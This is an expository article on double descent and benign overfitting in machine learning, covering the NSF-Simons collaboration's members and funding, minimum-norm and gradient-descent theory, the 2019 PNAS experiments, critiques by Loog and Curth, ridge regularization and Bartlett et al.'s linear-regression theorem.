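# Double descent and interpolation research in the NSF-Simons Collaboration on the Theoretical Foundations of Deep Learning

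## The classical view of overfitting and the collaboration that re-examined it

In double descent, a machine-learning model's error on new data falls as the model grows, rises to a peak near the size at which the model can first fit its training data exactly, and then falls again. Mikhail Belkin, Daniel Hsu and colleagues (2019) described the pattern under that name in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*. The second fall was surprising because textbooks had long warned that a model that fits noisy data exactly will predict badly. Yet deep learning, which trains large neural networks with many layers, often works well with models that fit their training data almost exactly. Starting in 2020, the NSF-Simons Collaboration on the Theoretical Foundations of Deep Learning set out to explain why, with a group of mathematicians, statisticians and computer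 scientists that included Belkin as a principal investigator.

### Training error, test error and the U-shaped curve

In supervised learning, a learning algorithm receives n examples, each consisting of an input x (such as the pixel values of a photograph) and a label y (such as "cat" or "dog"), and produces a function f that predicts the labels of new inputs. A loss function scores each prediction. The zero-one loss counts mistakes, and the squared loss is (f(x) − y)². Training error is the average loss on the n examples, and test error is the expected loss on a new example from the same source. Much of the literature calls these quantities empirical risk and risk. The theory usually assumes that the training examples and new examples are independent draws from the same probability distribution. In the survey *Fit without fear*, Belkin (2021) grants that this assumption has serious limitations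 and adopts it as the simplest case.

Nobody knows the distribution, so nobody can minimize test error directly. The standard substitute is to choose a class H of candidate functions and pick the one with the lowest training error. For a single function fixed in advance, the law of large numbers ensures that its training error is close to its test error once n is large. But training picks the function after looking at the data, and in a big class some functions will match the sample by luck. Vladimir Vapnik, who built the classical framework, therefore required uniform convergence: a guarantee that training error is close to test error for every function in the class at once. In its most common form the guarantee holds with high probability over the draw of the sample, and for every f in H:

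test error of f − training error of f ≲ √(capacity of H / n)

The sign ≲ hides constants and logarithmic factors. Capacity measures how rich the class is. One version, the Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension, is the largest number of points that functions in H can label in every possible way. If n is 10,000, then ignoring those factors, the bound on the gap is about 0.1 for a class of capacity 100 and 1 for a class of capacity 10,000. A bound of 1 is uninformative because no classifier can be wrong more than 100% of the time.

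Moving training error to the other side of the inequality shows that test error is at most training error plus the capacity term. Enlarging H lowers the smallest achievable training error, because there are more functions to choose from, but raises the capacity term. The sum of the two follows a U-shaped curve. It is high for very small classes, which cannot express the pattern in the data (under-fitting), and for very large ones, which can also express chance features of the sample (over-fitting). The bottom of the U is somewhere in between, and Vapnik recommended enlarging H until the two terms balance. Statisticians know a closely related idea as the bias-variance trade-off.

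This picture leads to the practical advice not to fit the training data exactly. Trevor Hastie, Robert Tibshirani and Jerome Friedman warned in *The Elements of Statistical Learning*, a standard textbook, that a training error of zero is a sign of overfitting, and that such a model usually does badly on new examples. Belkin also cites a book on nonparametric statistics that dismisses a procedure merely because it might pass through every data point.

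The advice goes further than the inequality, because an upper limit of 1 is compatible with any test error below 1. The right-hand arm of the U plots the guarantee, and it describes the model's actual error only if the guarantee is tight. Whether it is tight later became the main point of dispute. Doubts about the advice date back to at least 1995, when the statistician Leo Breiman asked why heavily parameterized neural networks do not overfit. In a 2017 tutorial, the deep-learning researcher Ruslan Salakhutdinov recommended that practitioners build a very big system and "make sure you hit the zero training error".

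### Fitting every example exactly

Interpolation means fitting every training example exactly, including those with noisy labels. Each example imposes one equation, f(x) = y, on the model's adjustable parameters. A model with fewer parameters than equations generally cannot satisfy them all. A model with more parameters than it needs to do so is over-parameterized, and the size at which an exact fit first becomes possible is the interpolation threshold. For a model with a single output and n training examples, the threshold is roughly n parameters. A classifier with K outputs needs about K times as many, so Belkin and colleagues estimated that ImageNet, an image collection with about a million examples and a thousand classes, might require a billion parameters, more than many of the networks then used on it had.

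Beyond the threshold, more than one solution fits the training data exactly, so training error cannot be used to choose among them. Some of these solutions predict well, but many predict terribly, as is easy to see with linear functions. The outcome depends on the inductive bias of the learning method, meaning whatever leads it to one solution over others that fit equally well. The bias may be explicit, as when a statistician adds a penalty on large parameters to the objective. When it comes from the training algorithm instead, it is called implicit regularization.

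The best-understood case is the minimum-norm solution, which has the smallest norm, or length, of all parameter settings that fit the data exactly. For a linear model f(x) = ⟨β, x⟩, where the angle brackets denote the inner product, it is the shortest vector β with ⟨β, xᵢ⟩ = yᵢ for every i. If the inputs xᵢ are linearly independent and form the rows of a matrix X, then β = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y.

A linear model with coefficients β = (β₁, β₂) fits a single training input x = (1, 2) with label 5 exactly whenever β₁ + 2β₂ = 5. The solutions include (5, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 2). The shortest solution is (1, 2), with length √5. It points in the same direction as the input because any component perpendicular to the input would add length without changing the prediction.

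### Why gradient descent finds the minimum-norm solution

Gradient descent is the basic training algorithm of the field. It starts from some parameter setting and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that lowers the training loss fastest. For linear least squares the loss is L(β) = ½ Σᵢ (⟨β, xᵢ⟩ − yᵢ)², and a step of size η is

β ← β − η Σᵢ (⟨β, xᵢ⟩ − yᵢ) xᵢ

Each term in the sum is the current error on example i multiplied by the input xᵢ, so every step is a weighted sum of training inputs. Let T denote the span of the inputs, which is the set of all such weighted sums. T contains the zero vector, so gradient descent that starts at zero starts in T, and adding elements of T never leads out of it. With a small enough step size, the algorithm converges to a minimizer of the loss, which in the over-parameterized case fits the training data exactly. This minimizer is also in T because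 T is closed.

An exact fit in T must be the shortest one. Let β be an exact fit in T and β′ any other exact fit. Both give the same prediction on every training input, so ⟨β′ − β, xᵢ⟩ = 0 for all i, and the difference β′ − β is perpendicular to everything in T, including β. By the Pythagorean theorem, ‖β′‖² = ‖β‖² + ‖β′ − β‖², which exceeds ‖β‖². So gradient descent ends at the minimum-norm solution even though its objective doesn't include the norm.

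The solution depends on the starting point. In the example above, a run that starts at (5, 0) never moves, because the loss there is already zero, and it ends with a vector more than twice as long as necessary. The argument also applies to any model that is linear in its trained parameters. Such models include kernel machines, which predict using a weighted sum of similarities between a new input and the training inputs, and neural networks in which only the last layer is trained. For networks in which all layers are trained, Belkin and colleagues had only experiments and some partial theory suggesting a similar bias.

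The choice of loss also matters. Classifiers usually train on the logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−y f(x))) with labels of +1 and −1, which approaches zero only as y f(x) goes to infinity, so there is no finite minimizer to converge to. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (2025), building on 2018 results by Daniel Soudry and colleagues and by Ziwei Ji and Matus Telgarsky, states that when the inputs are linearly independent, the parameter vector grows without limit while its direction converges to the maximum-margin direction, the unit vector w that maximizes the smallest value of yᵢ⟨w, xᵢ⟩. This implicit bias differs from the minimum-norm bias of the squared loss, so results for the squared loss do not automatically transfer.

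A more basic question about neural networks is why gradient descent can fit the data at all. Their training loss is not convex (bowl-shaped), and in the over-parameterized case it is not convex even close to a solution, because the exact fits generally form a curved surface. Belkin explains the success of training by a weaker property, the PL* condition, a variant of an inequality that Boris Polyak proposed in 1963: for some fixed μ > 0, ½‖∇L(w)‖² ≥ μL(w), where w stands for the parameters and L for the squared training loss. Under this condition, the gradient is nonzero wherever the loss is above zero, so gradient descent cannot get stuck at a bad local minimum. If the inequality holds throughout a large enough ball around the starting point, the ball contains an exact fit and the loss shrinks exponentially fast. One can take μ to be a lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue of the tangent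 kernel, an n × n matrix whose entries are inner products between the gradients of the model's predictions on the n examples. That eigenvalue is always zero when the model has fewer than n parameters but typically positive when it has more, and theorems guarantee that it stays positive throughout the ball for wide enough networks with a linear output layer. Interpolation also explains the speed of stochastic gradient descent, the variant in everyday use, which computes each step from a small random batch of examples. Normally the batches give different gradients even at the best parameter setting, so the parameters keep fluctuating unless the step size shrinks. At an exact fit every example has zero loss, so the fluctuations die out and a fixed step size gives exponential convergence. In Belkin's illustration, with a million examples and batches of ten, this reduces computation by a factor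 of 100,000 compared with full gradient descent. The sharp analysis covers only convex losses, however, and the evidence for the advantage in neural networks is experimental.

### The NSF-Simons collaboration

In August 2020 the US National Science Foundation and the Simons Foundation, a private funder of mathematics and science, announced two research teams on the theory of deep learning. According to NSF, each team would receive $10 million over five years. Johns Hopkins University led one team, THEORINET. Peter Bartlett, a statistician and computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, led the other, the Collaboration on the Theoretical Foundations of Deep Learning. In Berkeley's press release, republished by BigDATAwire as *UC Berkeley to Lead $10M NSF/Simons Foundation Project Studying Theoretical Basis* (2020), Bartlett said that much of the recent success in machine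 learning "contradicts a lot of our classical understanding of statistical methodology".

The Simons Foundation's *NSF-Simons Research Collaborations on the Mathematical and Scientific Foundations of Deep Learning* lists the members. Bartlett is the director, and the other principal investigators are Emmanuel Abbé (EPFL), Mikhail Belkin (UC San Diego), Amit Daniely (Hebrew University), Andrea Montanari (Stanford), Alexander Rakhlin (MIT), Nathan Srebro (Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago) and Roman Vershynin (UC Irvine). The co-investigators are Bin Yu (Berkeley), Elchanan Mossel (MIT) and Nike Sun (MIT).

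The team built its agenda on three hypotheses: that over-parameterization allows efficient optimization, that interpolation with implicit regularization enables generalization, and that depth lets networks express a richer range of functions by composing simple ones. The PL* condition gives one explanation for the first, and the minimum-norm argument is a first step toward explaining the second. The role of depth has proved harder to explain. In their survey *Deep learning*, Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021) remarked that none of the results they reviewed showed a benefit of depth for optimization or generalization, though they thought depth was likely crucial for expressing natural functions compactly.

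By 2024, the research had spread well beyond exact fitting. The opening talks at the MoDL Collaboration's May 2024 meeting in San Diego were on the capacity of the Ising perceptron, a linear classifier whose weights are all +1 or −1, and on teaching neural networks parity functions. That September, according to the Simons Foundation's *2024 Mathematical and Scientific Foundations of Deep Learning Annual Meeting*, Belkin spoke on grokking, a jump in test accuracy that comes only after a model fits its training data perfectly.

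The fifth-year meeting, on 25 and 26 September 2025, brought both teams together. The Simons Foundation's *2025 Mathematical and Scientific Foundations of Deep Learning Annual Meeting* lists talks on watermarks for text from language models, the dynamics of neural-network training, interactions between input features, graph neural networks and uses of algebra in model design. Two talks stayed close to the collaboration's original theme, and both described benefits of stopping training early. Bartlett extended the maximum-margin result to a broad family of deep networks, but pointed out that convergence is logarithmically slow, so the training path matters as well as its limit. He described over-parameterized settings in which stopping early gives better predictions than training to the limit. Srebro considered a "student" model with many random features that learns only from the labels of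 a "teacher" with few. Early stopping makes it possible for the student to become more accurate than its teacher.

By then the original funding period had ended. Grantome, a database of research grants, lists Berkeley's award (number 2031883) at $2 million, which is only part of the total, with a budget period from 1 September 2020 to 31 August 2025. Neither that entry nor the Simons Foundation's description of the program mentions an extension, but an entry for the original award might well not show one.

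Double descent itself did not come out of the collaboration. The 2019 paper appeared a year before the collaboration began, when Belkin, Ma and Mandal were at Ohio State University and Hsu was at Columbia. They acknowledged two other NSF grants and a Sloan fellowship, and Hsu is not on the collaboration's member list. The connection to Belkin's 2021 survey, *Fit without fear*, is less clear. Belkin thanks both foundations in it but gives no award numbers, and NSF's publication record for the survey lists a different award, 2050360. NSF's record for *Deep learning*, the survey by Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin, lists the collaboration's award, 2031883. The same award appears in the acknowledgements of two later papers on how models learn features from data, *Emergence in non-neural models* (2024), from Belkin's group, and *The Features at Convergence Theorem* (2025).

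## The double descent curve and what causes it

### The PNAS experiments

The clearest evidence in the 2019 paper, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS), comes from a model that can be fitted without iterative training. Belkin and colleagues took 10,000 images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and fitted them with random Fourier features. Each feature is a wave, φ(x; v) = exp(i⟨v, x⟩), where v is a fixed random vector. The model is a weighted sum of N such waves, so it amounts to a two-layer neural network with a frozen first layer. Least squares gives the weights directly. When N was larger than the number of examples n, they took the minimum-norm solution.

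For small N, test error followed the textbook U-shaped curve. It then climbed to a peak at N = 10,000, where the number of features equals the number of images and the classifier had no predictive ability. Past the peak, test error fell steeply to below the minimum of the U. As N goes to infinity, the model becomes a kernel machine, which outperformed the model at every finite N. The curves had the same shape for photographs (CIFAR-10), house numbers (SVHN), speech (TIMIT) and newsgroup posts.

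Double descent also appears, though less cleanly, in networks that train all their weights. Belkin and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer on 4,000 MNIST images in 10 classes, so the expected interpolation threshold was 4,000 × 10 = 40,000 parameters. Each hidden unit has 784 incoming weights (one per pixel), a bias and 10 outgoing weights, so a network reaches the threshold at about 50 hidden units. Test error peaked near that size and fell again for wider networks.

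Gradient descent can get stuck when the network is small, and a larger network may then end up with a higher training error than a smaller one, which hides the curve. To avoid this, they used "weight reuse" below the threshold. After training one network, they copied its weights into the next larger one, gave the extra hidden units small random weights, and trained again. This kept training error falling as the networks grew. Above the threshold, they used random starts. They also ran MNIST with random starts at every size, which tests whether the peak comes from changing the training procedure at the point where it appears. The peak was still visible, though the results varied much more.

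Belkin and colleagues extended the claim to random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. A tree splits the inputs into regions, called leaves, and predicts one value in each. They first let a single tree grow more leaves until it fit the training data, then averaged increasing numbers of full-grown trees. Test error followed a U in the first stage and fell again in the second. They built a similar two-stage curve for boosting, which adds small trees one at a time, each correcting the errors of the previous ones.

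### Why a larger model can have a smaller norm

Belkin and colleagues proposed that larger models predict better past the threshold because they can fit the data exactly with weights of smaller norm. If a model with N features fits the data exactly, adding a feature preserves that fit when the new weight is zero, and may allow another exact fit with a smaller norm. The minimum norm can therefore only fall or stay level as the model gains features. On MNIST, the norm of the weights peaked at N = 10,000, as did the test error, and then fell.

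The smallest illustration from Belkin and colleagues fits a curve through 10 points. The features are random ReLU functions, max(v₁x + v₂, 0), which are flat on one side of a random kink and sloped and straight on the other. Both 40 and 4,000 such features can fit the points exactly. The coefficient norm, scaled by √N, is about 695 with N = 40 features and about 159 with N = 4,000, and the second curve looks much smoother even though it also consists of straight pieces. Belkin and colleagues regard the preference for smooth fits as a form of Occam's razor.

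They also proved a theorem in support, for labels without noise. If the true function h\* belongs to the function space of the Gaussian kernel, then with high probability any exact fit h from that space differs from h\* by less than

A exp(−B (n / log n)^(1/d)) · (‖h\*‖ + ‖h‖)

at every point of the input domain, where d is the number of input dimensions and A and B are constants. The bound is smallest for the minimum-norm fit. As an account of the experiments it is weak. For MNIST, with d = 784 and n = 10,000, the quantity (n / log n)^(1/d) is about 1.01, and more data would hardly change it. The theorem supports a preference for small norms, but the evidence that small norms predict well on real images is experimental.

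The norm argument accounts for the second descent. It does not yet explain why even the shortest fit is so long at the threshold.

### An exact formula for the peak

Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, calculated the expected test error exactly for a case in which the peak is easy to trace. The label is a linear function of D independent standard Gaussian features plus noise, y = ⟨β, x⟩ + σε. The model sees only p of the features and fits them to n examples by least squares, taking the minimum-norm solution when p exceeds n. Write s for the squared norm of the true coefficients on the features the model uses, and r for the squared norm on the features it leaves out, plus the noise variance σ². The expected squared error on a new example is

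- r · (1 + p / (n − p − 1)) if p ≤ n − 2
- infinite if p is n − 1, n or n + 1
- s · (1 − n/p) + r · (1 + n / (p − n − 1)) if p ≥ n + 2

The omitted features count towards r because they are independent of the ones the model uses, so they act as additional noise. The factor after r measures how much fitting amplifies that noise. This is variance, the error that arises because the fit depends on the training sample. The term s · (1 − n/p) is the signal lost because n examples cover only n of the p directions in feature space and the minimum-norm solution is zero in the others.

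The error grows sharply near p = n even with a single training example. With one feature, the coefficient that fits the example exactly is y/x. If y contains noise η, this coefficient is off by η/x, which is very large when x is close to zero, and the average of its square over Gaussian x is infinite. With p features, the noise adds a vector of squared length η²/‖x‖² to the coefficients. Because ‖x‖² is now a sum of p squared Gaussians, it is rarely close to zero when p is large. For p of at least 3, the average of 1/‖x‖² is 1/(p − 2), which is 1 for three features and 1/98 for a hundred. With more examples, the matrix XXᵀ takes the place of ‖x‖². When p is close to n, some weighted combination of the training inputs nearly cancels to zero, and matching the same combination of the labels takes very large coefficients. The infinite error in the formula is an average over training sets, and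 any single training set almost surely gives a finite error.

Belkin, Hsu and Xu plot the case of n = 40 examples, D = 100 features, squared signal norm 1 and noise variance 0.04, with the p features chosen at random. On average, s is then p/100 and r is 1 − p/100 + 0.04.

| Features p | Effective noise r | Amplification | Lost signal | Expected test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.04 | 1 | 0 | 1.04 |
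| 20 | 0.84 | 2.05 | 0 | 1.72 |
| 38 | 0.66 | 39 | 0 | 25.7 |
| 42 | 0.62 | 41 | 0.02 | 25.4 |
| 60 | 0.44 | 3.11 | 0.20 | 1.57 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 1.68 | 0.60 | 0.67 |

Effective noise falls steadily down the table, so amplification alone produces the peak. The same calculation gives the expected squared norm of the fitted coefficients past the threshold, which is s · n/p + r · n/(p − n − 1). It falls from 25.2 at p = 42 to 1.33 at p = 60 and 0.43 at p = 100. The term r · n/(p − n − 1) also appears in the test error, so in this model the small-norm explanation and the variance explanation are the same.

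The example supports large models less than it may seem to. There is no first descent, because the best model with fewer than 40 features uses no features and predicts zero every time. The full model beats it only if the signal is strong enough relative to the noise, with ‖β‖²/σ² above D/(D − n − 1), or about 1.7 here. With a noise variance of 1 instead of 0.04, using all 100 features would give an error of 2.28, against 2 for predicting zero. Even in the original example, the full model's error of 0.67 is far above the noise floor of 0.04, because 40 examples can't determine 100 coefficients.

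The order in which features are added matters even more. Belkin, Hsu and Xu also consider a "prescient" modeller who adds the most relevant features first, with squared coefficients proportional to 1/j². The error still rises sharply around p = 40, but the formula gives a minimum of about 0.12 at 14 features, while using all 100 still gives 0.67. The classical advice to stop early in the list is therefore right when the modeller knows which features matter. Very large models do best when useful features are plentiful but individually weak, and nobody can tell in advance which to keep. Belkin, Hsu and Xu think this is common in machine learning, whereas scientists often design or select their features carefully.

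The peak can occur without label noise. At p = 38, omitted signal contributes 0.62 of the 0.66 total effective noise, so clean labels would still give an error of about 24. *Spectral bias and task-model alignment explain generalization in kernel regression*, however, describes a kernel regression in which the peak comes entirely from fitting noisy labels, so it disappears when the labels are clean. The paper contrasts this with random-feature models, where the peak comes from the random draw of the features.

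### Earlier sightings of the peak

Belkin and colleagues suggested that double descent "may have been historically overlooked", partly because classical statistics usually worked with a small, fixed set of features. Loog, Viering and colleagues objected in a 2020 letter to PNAS, *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent*, that earlier researchers had not overlooked it. Vallet and co-workers had shown double descent experimentally in 1989 for classifiers trained by minimum-norm linear regression. They varied the number of examples and kept the model fixed, but the effect depends on the ratio of examples to model size. In 1990 Manfred Opper and co-workers proved, for particular settings and infinitely large models, that test error improves on both sides of the point where this ratio is 1. In 2000 Robert Duin published curves on real data, with the number of features on the horizontal axis, that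 look much like those Belkin and colleagues later published.

Loog and colleagues also pointed out that some methods may have no peak in error. In Duin's experiments, the linear support vector machine, a classifier that seeks the widest margin between two classes, improved steadily where the error of minimum-norm regression peaked.

*REPLY TO LOOG ET AL* (2020), the authors' response in PNAS, is subtitled "Looking beyond the peaking phenomenon". In the October 2020 version of their paper, Belkin, Hsu and Xu cite several earlier works in which the curve appears and describe the letter by Loog and colleagues as a prehistory "that focuses on the curious peak in the curve". Loog and colleagues are plainly right that the curve was known earlier in linear models. But they grant that the PNAS findings go "significantly" beyond those for minimum-norm regression, since they include two-layer networks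 and random forests. The 2019 work was new in the breadth of its claim and in its argument that modern practice operates beyond the peak.

### Two complexity axes

Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023) raised a more serious challenge in *A U-turn on Double Descent*. They repeated the PNAS experiments on trees, boosting and random Fourier features and argued that the horizontal axis of each curve joins two different ways of adding parameters. In the forest experiment, the first part of the axis is the number of leaves in one tree, and the second part is the number of trees. When they varied the number of leaves with the number of trees fixed, they got a U-shaped curve or an L-shaped one that falls and levels off. Adding trees of a fixed size gave an L-shaped curve. Double descent appeared only when they switched from adding leaves to adding trees, and by switching earlier they could move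 the peak or remove it.

For trees and boosting this is hard to dispute, and Belkin and colleagues had called their own measure of capacity "hybrid". The random Fourier features are a harder case because the experimenter only adds features. Curth and colleagues use a result from linear algebra: once N exceeds n, the minimum-norm solution makes the same predictions as ordinary least squares on n new features, which a singular value decomposition builds from the inputs without using the labels. Up to N = n, each added feature adds a fitted coefficient. Beyond that, the number of fitted coefficients stays at n, and extra features only improve the n directions those coefficients apply to. When they separated the two effects, the error curve was again U-shaped in the number of fitted coefficients and L-shaped in the number of extra features. By holding the number of fitted directions below n,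 they also produced a second descent in models that never fit the data exactly.

They then replaced the parameter count with an effective number of parameters. All these methods predict with a weighted sum of training labels, f(x) = Σᵢ sᵢ(x) yᵢ, and the effective number is n times the average of Σᵢ sᵢ(x)² over the inputs of interest. For a predictor that averages the k nearest neighbours, it equals n/k. When measured on test inputs, the effective number stops growing at the switch and then falls, and plotting test error against it gives a U-shaped curve again. In the Gaussian example, it is about 42 for the model with 20 features, 1,600 for 42 features, 84 for 60 features and 27 for all 100 features.

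The effective number of parameters is proportional to the variance that label noise causes in the predictions, so the recovered U agrees with the variance explanation of the peak. It also shows that the raw parameter count is a poor measure of complexity past the threshold. But the peak still appears at N = n when random features are added without regularization, because the minimum-norm solution makes the switch there automatically. Curth and colleagues deliberately left out deep networks, so their argument doesn't settle the case that drew the most attention to double descent.

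### Removing the peak with ridge regularization

If amplified noise causes the peak, limiting the amplification should remove it. Ridge regression does this by minimizing the squared training error plus a penalty λ‖β‖². The singular values γ of the data matrix measure how strongly the examples vary in each direction. Without the penalty, noise with variance σ² contributes σ²/γ² in each direction the data covers, which becomes very large when γ is close to zero. With the penalty, the contribution is σ²γ²/(γ² + λ)², which never exceeds σ²/(4λ). The penalty also shrinks the true signal, which introduces some bias.

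*Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent* (Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues, 2020) studies a setting close to the worked example. The inputs are Gaussian with equal variance in all directions, and a model of size d is fitted to a random d-dimensional projection of them. The paper proves that if λ takes its best value for each d, expected test error never rises as d grows, for any number of examples, any noise level and any true coefficients. Trevor Hastie and co-workers had earlier reached a similar conclusion in the limit of infinitely many examples and features.

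Nakkiran and colleagues found the same in experiments that the theorem doesn't cover. Tuned ridge removed the peak in a model with random ReLU features trained on 500 images of clothing. They also trained five-layer convolutional networks on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. With tuned weight decay (the equivalent penalty for neural networks), test error fell almost steadily as the networks grew. The best penalty varied with model size, so the tuning has to be repeated for each model. Tuning also doesn't guarantee that more data will improve a fixed model. Nakkiran and colleagues constructed a two-dimensional problem, with rare but very noisy examples, in which even optimally tuned ridge does slightly worse with two training examples than with one.

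None of this contradicts the PNAS paper. Belkin and colleagues wrote there that regularization can weaken or mask the peak, and they gave early stopping as one reason why people who train neural networks seldom see it. The ridge results show that the peak is a property of models with too little regularization, and that a practitioner can avoid it by tuning the penalty. Large models keep their advantage after tuning, and in the setting of the theorem, a larger tuned model is never worse than a smaller one.

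### Double descent in deep networks and later work

Locating the threshold for deep networks takes care because a parameter count doesn't determine what a network can fit in practice. According to the Alignment Newsletter's summary, *Deep Double Descent*, also by Nakkiran and co-workers, defines the effective complexity of a training procedure as the size of the largest training set on which it reaches a training error of at most ε, with ε set to 0.1. The complexity therefore depends on how the network trains as well as on its size. Label noise also affects double descent. Nakkiran and colleagues chose the CIFAR-100 networks for their ridge experiments because that setting shows double descent even without added label noise.

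Later work has found double descent in larger networks while treating it as less unusual. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) shows it in both a ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network, and a linear model in which each feature is the label plus independent noise of variance 1. Each feature is a weak predictor alone, but the errors cancel in a weighted average, so a model that spreads its weight over many features can predict well. The paper argues that in the second descent larger models reach a similar training error but can be more compressible, meaning that a shorter description can specify them. If so, the larger network is simpler by a measure that doesn't use the norm of its weights. *Shaping double descent in quantum extreme learning through model design* (2026) studies the linear version in quantum computing. It starts with a proof for Gaussian features,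 which it adopts for clarity while acknowledging that they are seldom useful in practice, and then moves to less restrictive assumptions.

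## When fitting noisy data exactly does no harm

Test error can fall again past the interpolation threshold and still end up far above the noise floor, as it did in the worked example with 100 features. Benign overfitting is a stronger result, in which a model fits noisy labels exactly and its test error still approaches the noise floor, the lowest error any predictor could reach. This floor is above zero because the noise in new labels is unpredictable. A model's excess error is the gap between its test error and the noise floor.

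### One mislabelled corner

The simplest demonstration is geometric and needs no training algorithm. In *Overfitting or perfect fitting?*, Belkin, Hsu and Mitra (2018) analysed simplicial interpolation, which divides the region between the training inputs into simplices (triangles in two dimensions, tetrahedra in three) with training inputs at the corners. Inside each simplex, it predicts with the linear function that matches the labels at the corners.

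Suppose the training inputs are the corners of a simplex in d dimensions, with one corner at the origin and the others one unit along each axis. The correct label is +1 everywhere, but noise has flipped the label at the origin to −1. The linear function that fits these labels exactly is f(x) = 2(x₁ + … + x_d) − 1, which has the wrong sign only where the coordinates add up to less than ½. That region is a half-scale copy of the simplex, so it fills 1/2^d of the volume, which is a quarter in two dimensions and less than a thousandth in ten. This fraction is the same for a simplex of any shape. The nearest-neighbour classifier gives each point the label of the closest training input. In a simplex whose corners are all equally far apart, it is wrong on 1/(d + 1) of the volume, which is a third in two dimensions and an eleventh in ten.

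A single flipped corner is a favourable case, because at a constant noise rate the number of flipped corners grows with d. Belkin, Hsu and Mitra therefore also proved a general bound for regression. If the inputs are spread evenly over a suitable region and the true function is smooth, the excess squared error falls to at most 2/(d + 2) times the noise variance as the training set grows. The factor arises because each prediction is a weighted average of d + 1 noisy labels, and the squared weights add up to 2/(d + 2) on average at a random point in the simplex. The factor stays above zero for every d, but it falls from about 0.17 for d = 10 to 0.02 for d = 100.

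A weighted nearest-neighbour rule can fit noisy labels exactly and still have an excess error that tends to zero as the training set grows. It averages the labels of the k nearest training inputs, giving each the weight 1/‖x − xᵢ‖^α. The weight becomes infinite at a training input, so the rule reproduces that input's label exactly. Elsewhere it behaves much like an ordinary average over neighbours. Belkin, Hsu and Mitra proved that this convergence holds in any fixed dimension with suitable weights, and that for regression it happens at the best possible rate under standard smoothness assumptions. Luc Devroye and co-workers had shown in 1998 that a related rule converges. The fitted function has a narrow spike at each noisy example, but the share of the space taken up by spikes shrinks to zero as the training set grows.

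The spikes can still make predictions vulnerable to an adversary. With enough data, a mislabelled training example lies close to almost any input, so a tiny change to the input can flip a correct prediction. Belkin, Hsu and Mitra offered this as an explanation for adversarial examples, images that a network misclassifies after an imperceptible change. In his later survey, Belkin thought it plausible that several effects combine to produce them.

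### The theorem for linear regression

These rules compute predictions directly from the labels, whereas most machine learning fits parameters by optimization. Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out when the minimum-norm solution of linear regression overfits benignly. The answer depends mainly on the eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … of the inputs' covariance matrix, which are the variances of the data along perpendicular directions. Two versions of effective rank describe the directions that remain after removing the k largest:

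r_k = (Σ_{i>k} λᵢ) / λ_{k+1}

R_k = (Σ_{i>k} λᵢ)² / Σ_{i>k} λᵢ²

If m equal eigenvalues remain, both are m. If one of the remaining eigenvalues dwarfs the rest, both are close to 1.

Let k\* be the smallest k for which r_k is at least bn, where b is a constant. If k\* is less than a certain fraction of n, label noise with variance σ² adds an excess error of order

σ² (k\*/n + n/R_k\*)

Bartlett, Long and colleagues proved upper and lower bounds of this form, so the expression gives the excess error from fitting noise up to constant factors. If k\* is larger than that, or no such k exists, the expected excess error is at least a constant multiple of σ².

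The first term, k\*/n, is the usual error from estimating k\* coefficients from n examples by least squares. The second term is the error from fitting the noise with all the other directions. Suppose there are D of these, each with variance ε, and D is much larger than n. Along these directions, the training inputs are nearly perpendicular, and each has a squared length of about εD. To fit a noise value η in one label, the model adds a coefficient vector along that example's input with squared length of about η²/(εD). Over n examples, the squared lengths add up to about nσ²/(εD). A new input has variance ε in each of these directions, so the fitted noise changes its prediction by an average squared amount of about nσ²/D. This is small because the new input is nearly perpendicular to the training inputs along these directions.

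In their survey, Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin describe the fitted function in the benign cases as the sum of a simple part that predicts well and a spiky part that fits the noise, as in the nearest-neighbour rule.

Suppose there are n = 100 examples, one direction with variance 1 and D directions with variance ε. As long as εD is well below 100, r₀ = 1 + εD is too small to meet the theorem's condition and r₁ = D is large enough, so k\* = 1 and R₁ = D. Ignoring constants, the noise then adds σ²(1/100 + 100/D) to the test error. This is 0.02σ² for D = 10,000 but 0.51σ² for D = 200, even though the model still has twice as many parameters as examples. (If the constant b is above 2, D = 200 fails the condition, and the added error is still a constant multiple of σ² by the theorem.) Having more parameters than examples is therefore not enough to make the noise harmless, because the low-variance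 directions must outnumber the examples many times over.

The model must also recover the signal, which separately requires r₀ to be small compared with n. In the example, the small directions act like a ridge penalty of size εD and shrink the coefficient of the large direction by a factor of about n/(n + εD). With D = 10,000 and ε = 0.001, the coefficient keeps 91% of its size, and the squared error is less than 1% of the signal's variance. With ε = 0.1, it keeps only 9%, and the error is 83% of the signal's variance. The noise would still do little damage, but the model would also have used the small directions to fit most of the signal.

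Benign overfitting thus needs many low-variance directions whose total variance is also small. These requirements conflict, and for a fixed distribution in infinitely many dimensions they are almost incompatible. Bartlett, Long and colleagues considered eigenvalues of the form k^(−α) (ln(k + 1))^(−β) and found benign overfitting only when α = 1 and β > 1, where the eigenvalues decay barely fast enough to have a finite sum. Eigenvalues of 1/k², for example, decay too fast. The conditions are much easier to meet when the dimension is finite but grows faster than the sample size n. The main eigenvalues may then decay exponentially, provided that every direction also contains a little independent variation. The total of that variation must be small compared with n, though not exponentially small.

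The theorem is about the Euclidean norm, which gradient descent minimizes. Some popular optimizers favour other norms. In certain settings, for example, Adam picks the exact fit whose largest coefficient is smallest. In *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions*, Barzilai and Shamir (2026) extended the analysis to ℓ_p norms, which are based on the sum of the p-th powers of the coefficients' absolute values. They proved that overfitting can be benign for every p above 1, without assuming Gaussian data. Their conditions become harder to meet as p approaches 1. For p of 2 or more, the noise-absorbing coordinates must far outnumber the examples, while for p = 4/3 they must far outnumber the square of the number of examples. At p = 1, the norm statisticians use to find sparse solutions, the result can fail. If each input coordinate is a random sign times a constant, then for suitable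 noise the excess error grows at least like σ² log n with constant probability. Earlier positive results for p = 1 depended on Gaussian inputs.

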